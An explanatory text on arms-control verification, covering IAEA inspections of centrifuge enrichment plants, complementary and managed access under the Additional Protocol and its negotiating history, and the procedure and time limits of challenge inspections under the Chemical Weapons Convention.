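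Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula counts any visit on a cheating day as a success. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues (2021) point out in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* that uranium cylinders have no unique identifiers. An inspector could confirm that the declared number of cylinders is attached and still miss that the operator might have swapped one for an undeclared cylinder that looks the same.

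### Instruments that stay behind

Instruments left in the plant can cover the days between visits. An early monitor in Britain continuously measured enrichment in 22 product pipes, and inspectors in Britain and Japan carried a related portable device on limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) visits. Friend's summary, *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009*, reports that many delegates called the fixed monitor too expensive and the portable one too cumbersome for the little information it provided.

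The newer On-Line Enrichment Monitor sits on a pipe that serves a whole group of cascades, so a plant needs fewer monitors. One sensor counts gamma rays to find how much uranium-235 is in the pipe. Others measure temperature and pressure, which give the total amount of gas. The ratio of the two amounts gives the enrichment. However, someone could draw gas off before it reaches the monitor, a weakness that delegates at the Urenco conference had noted in a similar design, so inspectors still have to check the pipes upstream.

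The IAEA installed its first On-Line Enrichment Monitor at Natanz in Iran in 2016. Uranium gradually coats the inside of the pipe and emits the same gamma rays as the gas, so analysts must estimate and subtract the deposit's contribution. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes a successor that measures the gas and the deposit separately. Its designers are testing it at an IAEA centre in Britain.

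Load cells, the scales under cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations, provide another check, and operators already use them to run the plant. As a feed cylinder empties, the product and tails cylinders together gain the weight it loses. Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues, in *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, explain how inspectors can use a continuous record of these weights to judge whether a plant is running as declared.

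The Georges Besse II plant in France, one of the largest in the world, now works this way. The operator gives inspectors the load-cell readings only every 10 minutes, a rate the parties chose because more detailed data might have revealed commercial information or something about the centrifuges. The readings go to Euratom's servers, in dedicated rooms cut off from outside networks. A device that lets data travel in only one direction protects the plant from malicious code. Inspectors' software checks whether the uranium going into each part of the plant matches what comes out, and calculates the enrichment of every product and tails cylinder. If staff attached an undeclared feed cylinder, its changing weight would create a mismatch.

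The IAEA has used the system since November 2020. Vial and colleagues, who include staff of the IAEA and Euratom, report that the agency now spends 60% fewer person-days inspecting the plant. Euratom spends as many as before, partly because its inspectors maintain the equipment. Scheduled monthly inspections have stopped, and the operator no longer has to hold cylinders until an inspector arrives.

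But LFUA visits continue, including the walk through the cascade halls. The scales belong to the operator, so inspectors have to confirm that the readings are genuine and match what the plant is doing. Delegates at the 2009 conference had also agreed that there was no substitute for having inspectors on site.

At other centrifuge plants, inspectors attend an annual stocktaking and make further visits monthly, at random, or both. The IAEA aims to have all the uranium that flows through a plant available for checking, and to verify a random sample of at least a fifth of it. Inspectors visit the centrifuge halls in addition to these checks.

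### Is surprise access still good enough?

The strongest case against LFUA is that it can miss the production of highly enriched uranium, which it was meant to detect. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) concludes that unannounced visits can detect this production only if the operator needs 20 to 30 days to make enough for a weapon, which is likely only in a small plant. Under the mailbox formula, inspectors making 12 visits a year have about a 66% chance of arriving during a 30-day operation, but only about 29% if it takes 10 days. The Hexapartite terms were written for plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes, and several of today's plants are much larger.

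Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues would rely on permanent instruments at large plants and use visits to check them. This seems right, but an operator could get around the instruments by announcing that part of the plant is shut for maintenance. Goldston and colleagues suggest seals that report when someone opens a sampling port, sensors for the acid gas that escapes when someone cuts into a pipe, and cameras whose software reports changes in the piping without releasing images. An unusual signal would prompt an LFUA visit, so inspectors would no longer depend on luck to arrive at the right time. However, a few false alarms could quickly make the operator impatient.

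More instruments also produce more data about the centrifuges, and some delegates at the Urenco conference were already uneasy about who would see it. Host countries give security clearance to staff of the enrichment companies and Euratom, but not to IAEA employees. One option is to send very little data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues describe a daily coloured light, ranging from green for normal to red when so much data has been lost that inspectors can no longer verify anything. Goldston and colleagues think two bits from each instrument every six hours might be enough, one to show that it is working and one to signal that a human check is needed. But officials in Vienna could not use a green light to confirm that the instruments had worked properly. The French arrangement seems a better compromise, because inspectors can examine detailed records that stay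 in their custody.

Operators also complain of unequal treatment. In 2009 about three quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in nuclear-weapon states, in plants the IAEA did not inspect. The plants it did inspect in China, Brazil and Iran had different arrangements from the Hexapartite model. Inspecting more plants in the nuclear-weapon states would be fairer, but would use money and inspectors that the agency might need more in countries without nuclear weapons.

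Some delegates at the conference doubted that stricter checks at declared plants were worth much, since a determined state could build a secret one. LFUA cannot find a secret plant, but it can make one harder to supply. If a state cannot divert low-enriched uranium from its declared plant, its secret plant has to start from natural uranium and do about four times as much separative work for each weapon.

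## What does the Additional Protocol let inspectors see at short notice, and what may be withheld?

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA complementary access, the right to enter places that routine inspections do not cover. Inspectors need it to check, for example, whether the building next to a centrifuge hall contains a second plant, which surprise visits to the hall would not reveal. Most of the rules are in four articles of the model text, known as INFCIRC/540. Article 4 sets the permitted reasons for a visit and the notice a state receives. Article 5 lists the places, Article 6 lists what inspectors may do in each, and Article 7 sets out what the host may withhold.

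Suppose a state has a research centre with a reactor and 40 other buildings. During a routine inspection of the reactor's fuel, an inspector notices thick new power cables running into a building the state has declared as a furniture store. Under the safeguards agreement alone, the inspectors would probably have to leave and ask their Director General to request a special inspection. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can request access in writing and have inspectors inside the building two hours later.

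### Which places are open?

The access rights depend on the kind of place, as the articles reprinted in the IAEA's guidance for states show:

| Place | When the IAEA may ask | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | When it chooses, to check that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No substitute |
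| Declared mines, ore-concentration plants, and places with raw, exempted or waste nuclear material | When it chooses, for the same purpose | Look around, take environmental samples, count and measure the material, read records about it | No substitute |
| Decommissioned nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are still out of use | Same as on a nuclear site | No substitute |
| Other declared places, such as factories that make enrichment equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | Other means of answering the question |
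| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the question open | Samples from nearby, or other means |

For the last two kinds of place, a state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, without delay. This exception probably exists because many governments worried during the negotiations that their constitutions might not let them send foreign inspectors into private premises. A state that is able to provide access but doesn't want to could also use the exception.

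Environmental samples are usually surface wipes, like those inspectors take at enrichment plants. At a location the IAEA has chosen itself, inspectors must start with these samples. They will see some of the room while they wipe the benches, but they can insist on a full look around only if the results do not settle the matter. Wipes alone can expose a problem. The IAEA's Director General told the Board that samples taken in 2019 and 2020 at three places Iran had not declared contained man-made uranium particles.

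The negotiators argued longest about the second column of the table. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, several states without nuclear weapons, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, wanted to allow access only when the agency had a question about a state's declaration. Brazil wanted to require a "significant" inconsistency. Australia, Greece, Sweden and others objected that this would defeat the purpose, because Iraq had hidden work inside a declared nuclear centre and inspectors might never have had a specific question about the right building.

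Under the compromise, the agency needs a question to justify access only at places away from nuclear sites and nuclear material. Governments could accept this more easily because they already regulated their nuclear sites closely, while most of the other places belonged to private companies. The agency decides for itself whether it has a question, and it may rely on any information it has, including press reports and tips from other governments. Korea proposed limiting the evidence for some visits to what the state had submitted and what earlier access had shown, but nobody supported the idea.

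The protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". No one defined either word, and some delegations did not see the difference between them. The idea seems to be that inspectors should not work through a list of buildings as they would an inventory of uranium. Germany suggested random sampling, but the final text says the agency chooses places "on a selective basis".

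When inspectors can visit only a few buildings, choosing them by clues works better than choosing at random. Suppose one of the research centre's 40 other buildings hides a laboratory, and inspectors enter two at random on each visit. After five visits they will have seen at most ten buildings, so their chance of having found the laboratory is at most 25%, even if nobody moves it between visits. Following clues such as power cables should give them a much better chance.

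### From question to report

Suppose a trade magazine reports that a pump factory across town has started making centrifuge housings, work the state should have declared but has not. Because the factory is away from any nuclear site, the IAEA needs a question to justify a visit. Here it can ask why the reported work is missing from the state's declaration.

The agency would normally begin by asking the state to explain. Article 4 requires it to offer this chance before requesting access, unless it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The article also bars the agency from drawing conclusions until the state has had an opportunity to reply. This wording is in the British version, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), which follows the model closely here. The magazine may be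 wrong, and sending a letter takes less work than an inspection. But if the magazine is right, the factory will have warning well before the formal notice.

If the answer does not satisfy the agency, it sends a written notice at least 24 hours before the visit, giving its reasons and saying what the inspectors will do. British negotiators worried that a state might delay the visit by disputing those reasons. Unless the state agrees otherwise, inspectors can enter only during regular working hours, so a notice that arrives on a Friday afternoon usually means a visit on Monday.

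At the factory, government representatives may accompany the inspectors but may not delay or impede them. Because the state has not declared the factory, the inspectors take wipe samples first. If it had declared the factory, they could also look around and read its production and shipping records straight away.

Inspectors need approval to use new kinds of instruments. Several states wanted a veto over unfamiliar techniques, while Germany thought it unacceptable to use a technique in some countries and not in others. The negotiators decided that, for most places, the IAEA's Board must agree to a technique after the agency has consulted the state. They understood agreement to mean that the Board reviews the technique and nobody objects. At a place like the pump factory, however, the state itself must agree to anything beyond taking samples, looking around and using radiation detectors.

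The agency must tell the state about each activity within 60 days of carrying it out. It must report its findings on any question it raised with the state as soon as possible, and within 30 days of establishing them. Once a year it also sends the state its conclusions from all its work under the protocol. Article 15 sets separate rules for keeping what inspectors learn confidential.

### How much warning does the host get?

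The IAEA's staff first proposed that inspectors already on a site need not give notice. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany replied that states should always have 24 hours' notice. Algeria later asked for 36 hours, Egypt and Syria asked for 48, and towards the end Syria and Saudi Arabia suggested that even 72 might be necessary.

The staff answered that, for example, it would be unreasonable to make an inspector in a control room wait until the next day to find out what is behind a door. A wait could be reasonable for a neighbouring building that isn't used every day, because someone may have to find the key, and the officials escorting the inspectors might not have permission to enter.

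In field trials, inspectors already at a site who asked to see another place on it got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases, so two hours should be ample for a host that wants to cooperate. The trials could not show how an unwilling host would behave, since the states involved had agreed to take part and presumably had nothing to hide. Inspectors can still compare other hosts with those in the trials, and a host that regularly needs the full two hours is much slower.

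The final rule generally requires at least 24 hours' notice, or at least two hours if inspectors ask to see another place on a site during a visit already under way. "In exceptional circumstances" the notice can be shorter than two hours. Japan understood this to mean something like "hot pursuit", or a danger of the kind that had existed in Iraq. The IAEA's staff found "hot pursuit" too dramatic and wanted to include cases where an inspector simply sees something puzzling. The protocol does not define "exceptional circumstances", and according to Rosenthal and colleagues the agency alone decides when the exception applies.

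Two hours' notice often gives inspectors little surprise, because the state usually knows already that they are coming to the site. It may have had a week's notice of a check on the reactor's design, for example, and emptied the furniture store in that time. The agency could avoid this by making an unannounced routine inspection and then asking for complementary access on the spot. The negotiators never discussed that combination, though Rosenthal and colleagues assume that the two-hour rule would apply. Combining the two seems the best way to use the protocol on a nuclear site.

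The other weakness is delay after the notice. Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, list reasons why inspectors might have to wait at a nuclear plant:

- A government escort or an essential member of staff has not arrived.
- The inspectors have to take safety training or pass through a radiation scanner.
- The area is contaminated.
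- The guards do not know what to do.

All of these happen at honest plants, and a dishonest operator could stage any of them to gain time to remove or disguise something.

Curtis and colleagues suggest monitoring equipment that operators would switch on when a notice arrives, much like the cameras proposed for centrifuge plants. The equipment would record when it was switched on. They expected it to cost too much for the fuel factories, small research reactors and fuel-examination laboratories in the study. It would not help at the pump factory, because the IAEA has no equipment at places it did not know about. Inspectors there have to hope that the host has left traces behind, since it is probably easier to move a machine in 24 hours than to remove every particle that came off it.

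### What may the host hide?

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to keep proliferation-sensitive information from spreading, to protect information that is proprietary or commercially sensitive, or to comply with rules on safety and physical protection. Physical protection means guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage. Germany gave the example of site maps that nobody may take off the premises. Australia pointed out that some plants in tense parts of the world need unusually strict security, and that inspectors don't need to know the details of it.

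In a simple example of managed access from the IAEA's guidance, the host marks out a route through a building that avoids dangerous areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for. The host can also use covers and closed doors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a longer list of such measures.

The restrictions must still let the agency do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a question prompted the visit, the inspectors must also be able to resolve it.

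In the furniture store, the state might explain that the cables supply a workshop where a company is developing a secret electric motor. The company could cover the motor and ask inspectors to stay behind a line on the floor. They could still see the equipment's size, measure radiation and take wipe samples from the floor and the outside of the cover, which may well be enough to rule out uranium work. If the company instead locks the back half of the building and shows them only the front, the inspectors learn almost nothing, because a state that was cheating would put its centrifuges in the back.

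Germany objected to an early draft that referred to "determining" the absence of undeclared activities, arguing that in practice nobody can determine that something is absent. The IAEA's staff replied that they did not claim they could do this for a whole country, but that it should be possible for a specific place. This seems right, since inspectors can search a whole building. The chairman's next draft used "assurance" instead, and the United States had "credible" added, so inspectors need more than the host's word but not proof.

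Brazil wanted to delete the reference to the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, and let the agency insist only on resolving an inconsistency. That would have made restrictions much easier to abuse, because the company could have answered the inspectors' one question by showing them where the cables went, then kept the rest of the building closed.

### Why national security is not on the list

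The IAEA's staff left managed access out of their first draft of the protocol, because the existing safeguards agreements already allowed some restrictions. They soon realised that wider access would need its own rule. Governments then proposed more and more grounds for restricting it:

| Ground | Who proposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety; proprietary or commercial information | IAEA staff | Accepted |
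| Physical protection | Belgium | Accepted |
| Proliferation-sensitive information | Germany | Accepted |
| National security | Australia | Dropped |
| Classified information | Germany | Dropped |
| Confidential or restricted information | Mexico | Dropped |

The Netherlands opposed protecting classified information because a state could put that label on anything. The United States wanted few grounds for managed access, to avoid a system in which everything was subject to it. The IAEA's staff also argued that a short list of grounds was essential to keep states from undermining the new rights.

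The October 1996 draft still included "national security" in brackets, as an option. By January 1997 Australia opposed the phrase, which it had proposed itself, arguing that states could interpret it in different ways. It suggested protecting information that could help spread nuclear weapons instead. This covered the best reason for secrecy without giving every defence ministry a general excuse to withhold information. Germany, which had mostly been concerned about centrifuge technology and physical protection, supported the narrower wording.

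Germany had also wanted managed access to be mandatory. The staff refused, saying they could not insist on it if a state did not want it. So the protocol lets a state protect a centrifuge design but does not require it to. A careless host might show inspectors more than other countries would want, and those countries would have to rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's confidentiality rules.

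The short list also leaves states some discretion, because each state decides for itself which items belong in the permitted categories. As with safeguards agreements, a state cannot refuse access merely because a site is military, but a government that wants to hide a radar could call its design proprietary, often truthfully. The IAEA's main protection against abuse is therefore the requirement of credible assurance, which applies whatever reason the state gives.

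### Should states list their secrets beforehand?

The IAEA's staff originally wanted states to say in their declarations where they might restrict access. South Africa thought this was impractical because a state could hardly keep such information up to date for every building. Belgium, Germany and Korea later tried to delete the requirement. The United States and seven other countries defended it, pointing out that the draft asked for the information only "to the extent possible".

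The staff reported that states in the field trials had easily named in advance the places where they might restrict access, and that this had helped to avoid surprises. A state did not have to explain what it would restrict there. Even so, the final version of the protocol says that a state "may" tell the agency in advance, so it can also wait until inspectors ask to enter.

States have good reason to want the choice of whether to list their sensitive sites in advance. A complete list would show anyone who stole it where a country keeps its most sensitive equipment. Buildings also change use, and a state should not lose the right to protect a new process because its last declaration was a few months old.

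Without a list, though, the two sides may have to agree on restrictions in the two hours before a visit. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record to explain how this would work. They suggest settling the method in the Subsidiary Arrangements, which also set the details of routine inspections. But a state can use managed access before any such arrangements exist, so the two sides could still have to negotiate when inspectors arrive. In later guidance, the IAEA tells states to identify in advance the places where they are likely to want managed access. An honest host benefits from this, because a request to protect a secret will look less like an excuse if the host raised it long before the visit.

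### Who decides when the two sides disagree?

The state decides what is sensitive. If protecting it would stop inspectors from doing what the IAEA has decided is necessary, Article 7 puts the agency's needs first, without exception.

Greece wanted to add that the agency could carry out the activities "it deems necessary". The chairman said the words were superfluous because everyone already understood that the agency would decide. That understanding is recorded in the minutes of the meeting but not in the treaty, so a state that wanted a dispute could argue that the treaty does not specify who judges what is necessary.

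Inspectors also cannot force their way in. If a host refuses to remove a cover, they can propose another way to answer their question, such as measuring radiation through the cover. According to Kerr and Nikitin, if the host rejects every alternative, the Director General can call for a special inspection, which may need the Board's approval. North Korea defied this procedure.

The agency can also apply a milder form of pressure. It can reach its broader conclusion about a state only after it has carried out whatever complementary access it needed and dealt with every question that arose, so a host that blocks a visit puts this conclusion at risk. Most governments probably value their good standing enough to compromise, but this pressure will not move a government that is building a bomb.

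### The American exclusion

The United States opposed a national security exception for other countries but took one for itself. It could do so because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, and each chose which parts of the protocol to adopt. President Clinton wrote to the Board in May 1997 that the United States would apply every provision except where doing so involved information or locations of "direct national security significance".

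This was still a broad offer by the standards of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Britain and France accepted complementary access but tied their protocols to activities involving states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China made offers similar to the British and French ones but did not include complementary access.

The American exclusion restricts inspectors much more than managed access does. Under Article 7, inspectors enter the building and the host covers what it needs to protect, but the exclusion lets the government keep them out entirely, without having to give them credible assurance about what is inside. Clinton's letter gave the IAEA no part in deciding which places qualify.

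The American exclusion does little harm to verification, because the United States is known to have nuclear weapons and the IAEA is not trying to show otherwise. Access there is useful mainly for learning about other countries, for example by checking American exports against what the buyers have declared. The British protocol follows the same reasoning. Its Article 7 requires only that restrictions leave inspectors able to resolve a question or inconsistency, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text does not mention credible assurance of absence. In a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons, an exclusion like the American one would defeat the purpose of inspections, since a secret bomb programme would itself qualify as a matter of national security.

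Letting the host judge for itself what to exclude raises a fairness problem, even if it makes little difference to what inspectors need to know. Japan, with German support, stressed during the negotiations that the nuclear-weapon states should take on commitments in "a certain degree of parallelism" with everyone else, and such an exclusion is hard to reconcile with that principle.

### How an American site prepares

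In the United States, OpenJurist's *22 USC 8122* requires the government to give a site's owner or operator written notice as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for access. The notice states the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA selected the site, what the inspectors will do, when they will arrive, how long they expect to stay, and their names. If officials cannot deliver the notice to anyone, they may post it prominently at the site. The inspectors and their government escorts must show credentials before they enter.

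The law also lists what the company can normally withhold. Unless the protocol requires it, an inspection does not cover financial, sales, pricing, personnel, patent or research data, or files kept to comply with environmental and workplace safety rules. Production and shipping data are exceptions because Article 6 lets inspectors read such records at factories. A company can use this list to separate its files well before an inspection. The list is more specific than Article 7, which leaves the host to work out what counts as commercially sensitive.

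The law also provides for warrants, and a warrant can change the scope of the visit. An owner who insists on one could make the deadline hard to meet, because the government has to receive the IAEA's request, notify the owner and possibly go to court within 24 hours, or within two hours if inspectors are already on the site.

Much of the government's preparation is paperwork. The U.S. Department of Energy lists the deadlines in a one-page summary of the protocol from 2021. A state makes its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, updates it by 15 May every year, and reports exports of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter. It must also issue inspectors with one-year, multiple-entry visas, because having to apply for a new visa before each trip would warn the state that inspectors were coming. Site staff should also have fewer questions to answer during an inspection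 if the declaration already describes their buildings correctly.

### How many states does this cover?

According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025. Of these, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

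It is harder to say how often inspectors use their right of complementary access. Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 field verifications for 2025, but that figure covers visits in general, so only some of them can have been complementary access.

The number of states with the broader conclusion rose from 74 to 75 in the IAEA's statement for 2024, according to a summary table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. It was still 75 a year later. The legal right of access is evidently not enough on its own for the IAEA to reach this conclusion.

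In November 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia, which has no Additional Protocol, sent the IAEA a draft safeguards text that uses the protocol's notice periods without its wider access. The text would accompany a planned nuclear cooperation deal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the draft gives inspectors access at two hours' notice if they are already on a covered site and at 24 hours' notice otherwise, but only to places on declared sites. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory" while acknowledging that the protocol provides more access. Inspectors could enter the furniture store on a declared site, but they would need the state's consent or a special inspection to enter the pump factory across town.

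## How does a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention work?

In a challenge inspection, one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention asks the OPCW to inspect a suspicious site in another member state. The site can be a chemical plant, an air base or a missile laboratory, declared or not, and the other state may not refuse. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so evidence of how one would work comes from the treaty text and practice inspections.

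Suppose a government has intelligence that a neighbouring country is making nerve agent in a defence laboratory. The neighbour has never declared the laboratory to the OPCW and says it develops missiles.

### Asking questions first

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should first try to clear up doubts by asking each other. A government can ask directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, and the other state has ten days to answer. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom questioned Russia through the Council on 5 March 2026. According to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), Russia responded on 13 March, and France wrote again about the exchange in May.

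If the answer is inadequate, the government can ask for more, and the Council can call for a group of experts to examine the available information. None of these steps gives anyone the right to enter a site.

A state does not have to ask for clarification before requesting a challenge inspection. Asking can backfire, because the suspected state has ten days to reply and could use them to clean the laboratory. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed this choice. They preferred consultation for minor concerns, but thought that evidence of chemical weapons production justified going straight to a challenge inspection. They also expected many governments to see a request without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face".

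### From the request to the report

The requesting government sends its request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The request gives the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The Convention sets no standard of proof. The requesting government can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, although a state making nerve agent can probably guess which site they will inspect.

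The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accusing nor the accused government may vote. Abstaining or missing the meeting therefore has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed. If both governments sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if any nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

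*Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets most of the later time limits. The table shows how they would apply to the undeclared laboratory if the government made its request at 8 a.m. on a Monday, the inspectors arrived after the minimum notice, and the neighbour then used all the time it was allowed.

| Step | Time limit | Example |
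|---|---|---|
| Council can stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspectors reach the point of entry | As soon as possible | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
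| Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits | 36 hours after arrival | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after arrival | Saturday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after entry, unless the inspected state agrees to more | The next Wednesday, 8 a.m. |

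The accusing government draws a perimeter round the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it has to enclose the whole of the original and should run close to it. The host might move the line outwards to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building while they wait, or to give them more ground to search. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line applies.

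If the host takes all the time it is allowed, nobody has to record what leaves the site for a full day after the host learns the location. For the next day, the only record may be the host's own, and according to Tucker the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". From Wednesday evening, the inspectors can film the exits, keep traffic logs and search vehicles, under managed access if necessary. But they may not search people or private cars, so a scientist could still drive home with the laboratory notebooks. During one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums.

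While they wait outside, inspectors can also take wipes and sample air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. This makes the days of waiting less useful to a guilty host, because scrubbing its rooms might wash evidence into the waste water that inspectors are sampling.

Experts disagree about whether a host may always take the full 108 hours. The US Department of Defense has treated the period as an absolute right, a position Tucker calls controversial. The wording of Part X supports the critics, since it requires access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours only as the outer limit. Even a cooperative government may need part of that time to find out who owns the site, obtain a map and put away sensitive items. It has much less to prepare at a declared plant for scheduled chemicals, so it must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours and let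 them in after a briefing of at most three hours.

The 84 hours inside run day and night. Inspectors need four to six hours to set up their mobile laboratory, and they must take a sample within about the first 36 hours to be confident of having the result before they leave. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site, so inspectors must decide quickly which drains, drums and benches to sample.

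The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days of the inspection.

### What the inspected state owes in return for secrecy

In a challenge inspection, Part X expressly lets the inspected state take the measures it needs to protect national security. Without this rule, few governments would probably have agreed to open their military bases at a rival's request. Negotiators later kept this protection out of the Additional Protocol.

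The inspected state must still allow as much access inside the requested perimeter as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may not use those rules or national security to hide a breach. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way. This duty covers each building, container or vehicle that inspectors have not fully seen. For instance, the host might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

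The inspectors also have a duty to start with the least intrusive method that could work, collect only facts related to the suspected breach, and keep no material that turns out to be irrelevant. If they found a new missile engine in the laboratory, they could not put its design in their report.

Tucker describes managed access as a negotiation in which a host can use a restriction only if the inspectors agree to it. But Part X does not name anyone to settle disagreements, and it does not give the inspecting agency's needs priority, as Article 7 of the Additional Protocol does. The inspectors' main recourse is their report, which goes to every member state and must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did,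 the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

The accusing government may also send an observer, who can make recommendations to the inspectors and stay in touch with that government's embassy. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. Observers are a particular risk to secrets because they do not share the inspectors' duty of confidentiality. In one British mock inspection, the person playing the observer had instructions to gather intelligence, and the hosts confined them to a small room. The observer called a press conference and accused the hosts of concealing essential information.

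### The measures one by one

Part X lists measures that the inspected state may take. In the missile laboratory they would work like this.

Staff can remove sensitive papers, such as missile designs, from the offices. Inspectors can still examine the benches, pipes, fume cupboards and waste drums. But if the host also removes purchase orders, logbooks or overtime sheets, inspectors lose evidence that could show a missile laboratory has been buying ingredients of nerve agent. They should therefore ask for those records separately.

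Staff can cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers and other electronics. A cover hides an object's shape, markings and connections but leaves its size and surroundings visible. Size matters most, because inspectors can see when a covered object is too small to be something like a reactor vessel. At the sensitive British site that Cooper (1990) describes in *Inspections on Request*, every covered object was too small to contain anything relevant to the Convention. A covered missile is large enough to carry a chemical warhead, but inspectors may be able to use X-rays, ultrasound or neutrons to rule one out without seeing the missile's design.

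Site staff can log off computers and switch off instrument displays. This hides research data, but also readings that might reveal what a piece of chemical equipment was doing. The equipment and its chemical traces remain. Inspectors may lose little, because in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit computer forensics experts and teams could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed.

The host can limit sample analysis to checking for the Convention's listed chemicals and their breakdown products. A sample from the drains would then show whether the laboratory had handled a listed nerve agent, but would not expose the recipe of a new rocket fuel. However, a new agent missing from the lists would also go unreported.

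In exceptional cases, the host can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. Tucker gives the example of a pilot plant, where the team waits at the door while one member walks through to check for forbidden work. This limits the number of people who could leak details of the process, but the rest of the team has to rely on one person's observations, and a weapons specialist could miss something a chemist would recognise.

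The remaining measure on the list, random selective access, lets inspectors enter only some of the buildings or rooms, but they choose which ones. The two sides can also agree on measures that aren't on the list. Cooper mentions controlling conversation carefully, which hosts easily overlook.

### Choosing rooms at random

Random selective access came from British practice inspections. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation at the negotiations, recalls that inspectors in the early exercises had to argue for every bit of access. If they finally got into a building and found it empty, they often became more suspicious and demanded more access.

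At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts instead invited the inspectors to choose 20% of the storage bunkers. The inspectors waited while staff covered sensitive features inside, with checks to make sure nobody carried anything out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let inspectors choose up to 20% of them. The limit and the covers prevented the inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, from working out what the building was for.

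Suppose the missile laboratory has 40 similar rooms and inspectors choose 8 at random. If one room contains forbidden work, the chance that they choose it is 8/40, or 20%.

If three rooms contain forbidden work, it is easiest to calculate the chance that the inspectors miss all of them. The first forbidden room has a 32/40 chance of being among the 32 they do not choose. If it is, the second has a 31/39 chance of being there too, and then the third has a 30/38 chance:

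Chance of missing all three = 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 ≈ 0.502

The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − 0.502, or about 50%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of rooms inspectors may enter.

| Forbidden rooms among the 40 | Inspectors enter 8 | Inspectors enter 16 | Inspectors enter 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 8 | 86% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

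Random selection works much better against a large operation than a small one. To have a 90% chance of finding a single forbidden room, inspectors would have to enter 36 of the 40, which would leave the host little secrecy. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise forbidden work when they see it and nobody moves it after they choose the rooms. To make sure nobody does, they would have to watch the corridors as well as the gates.

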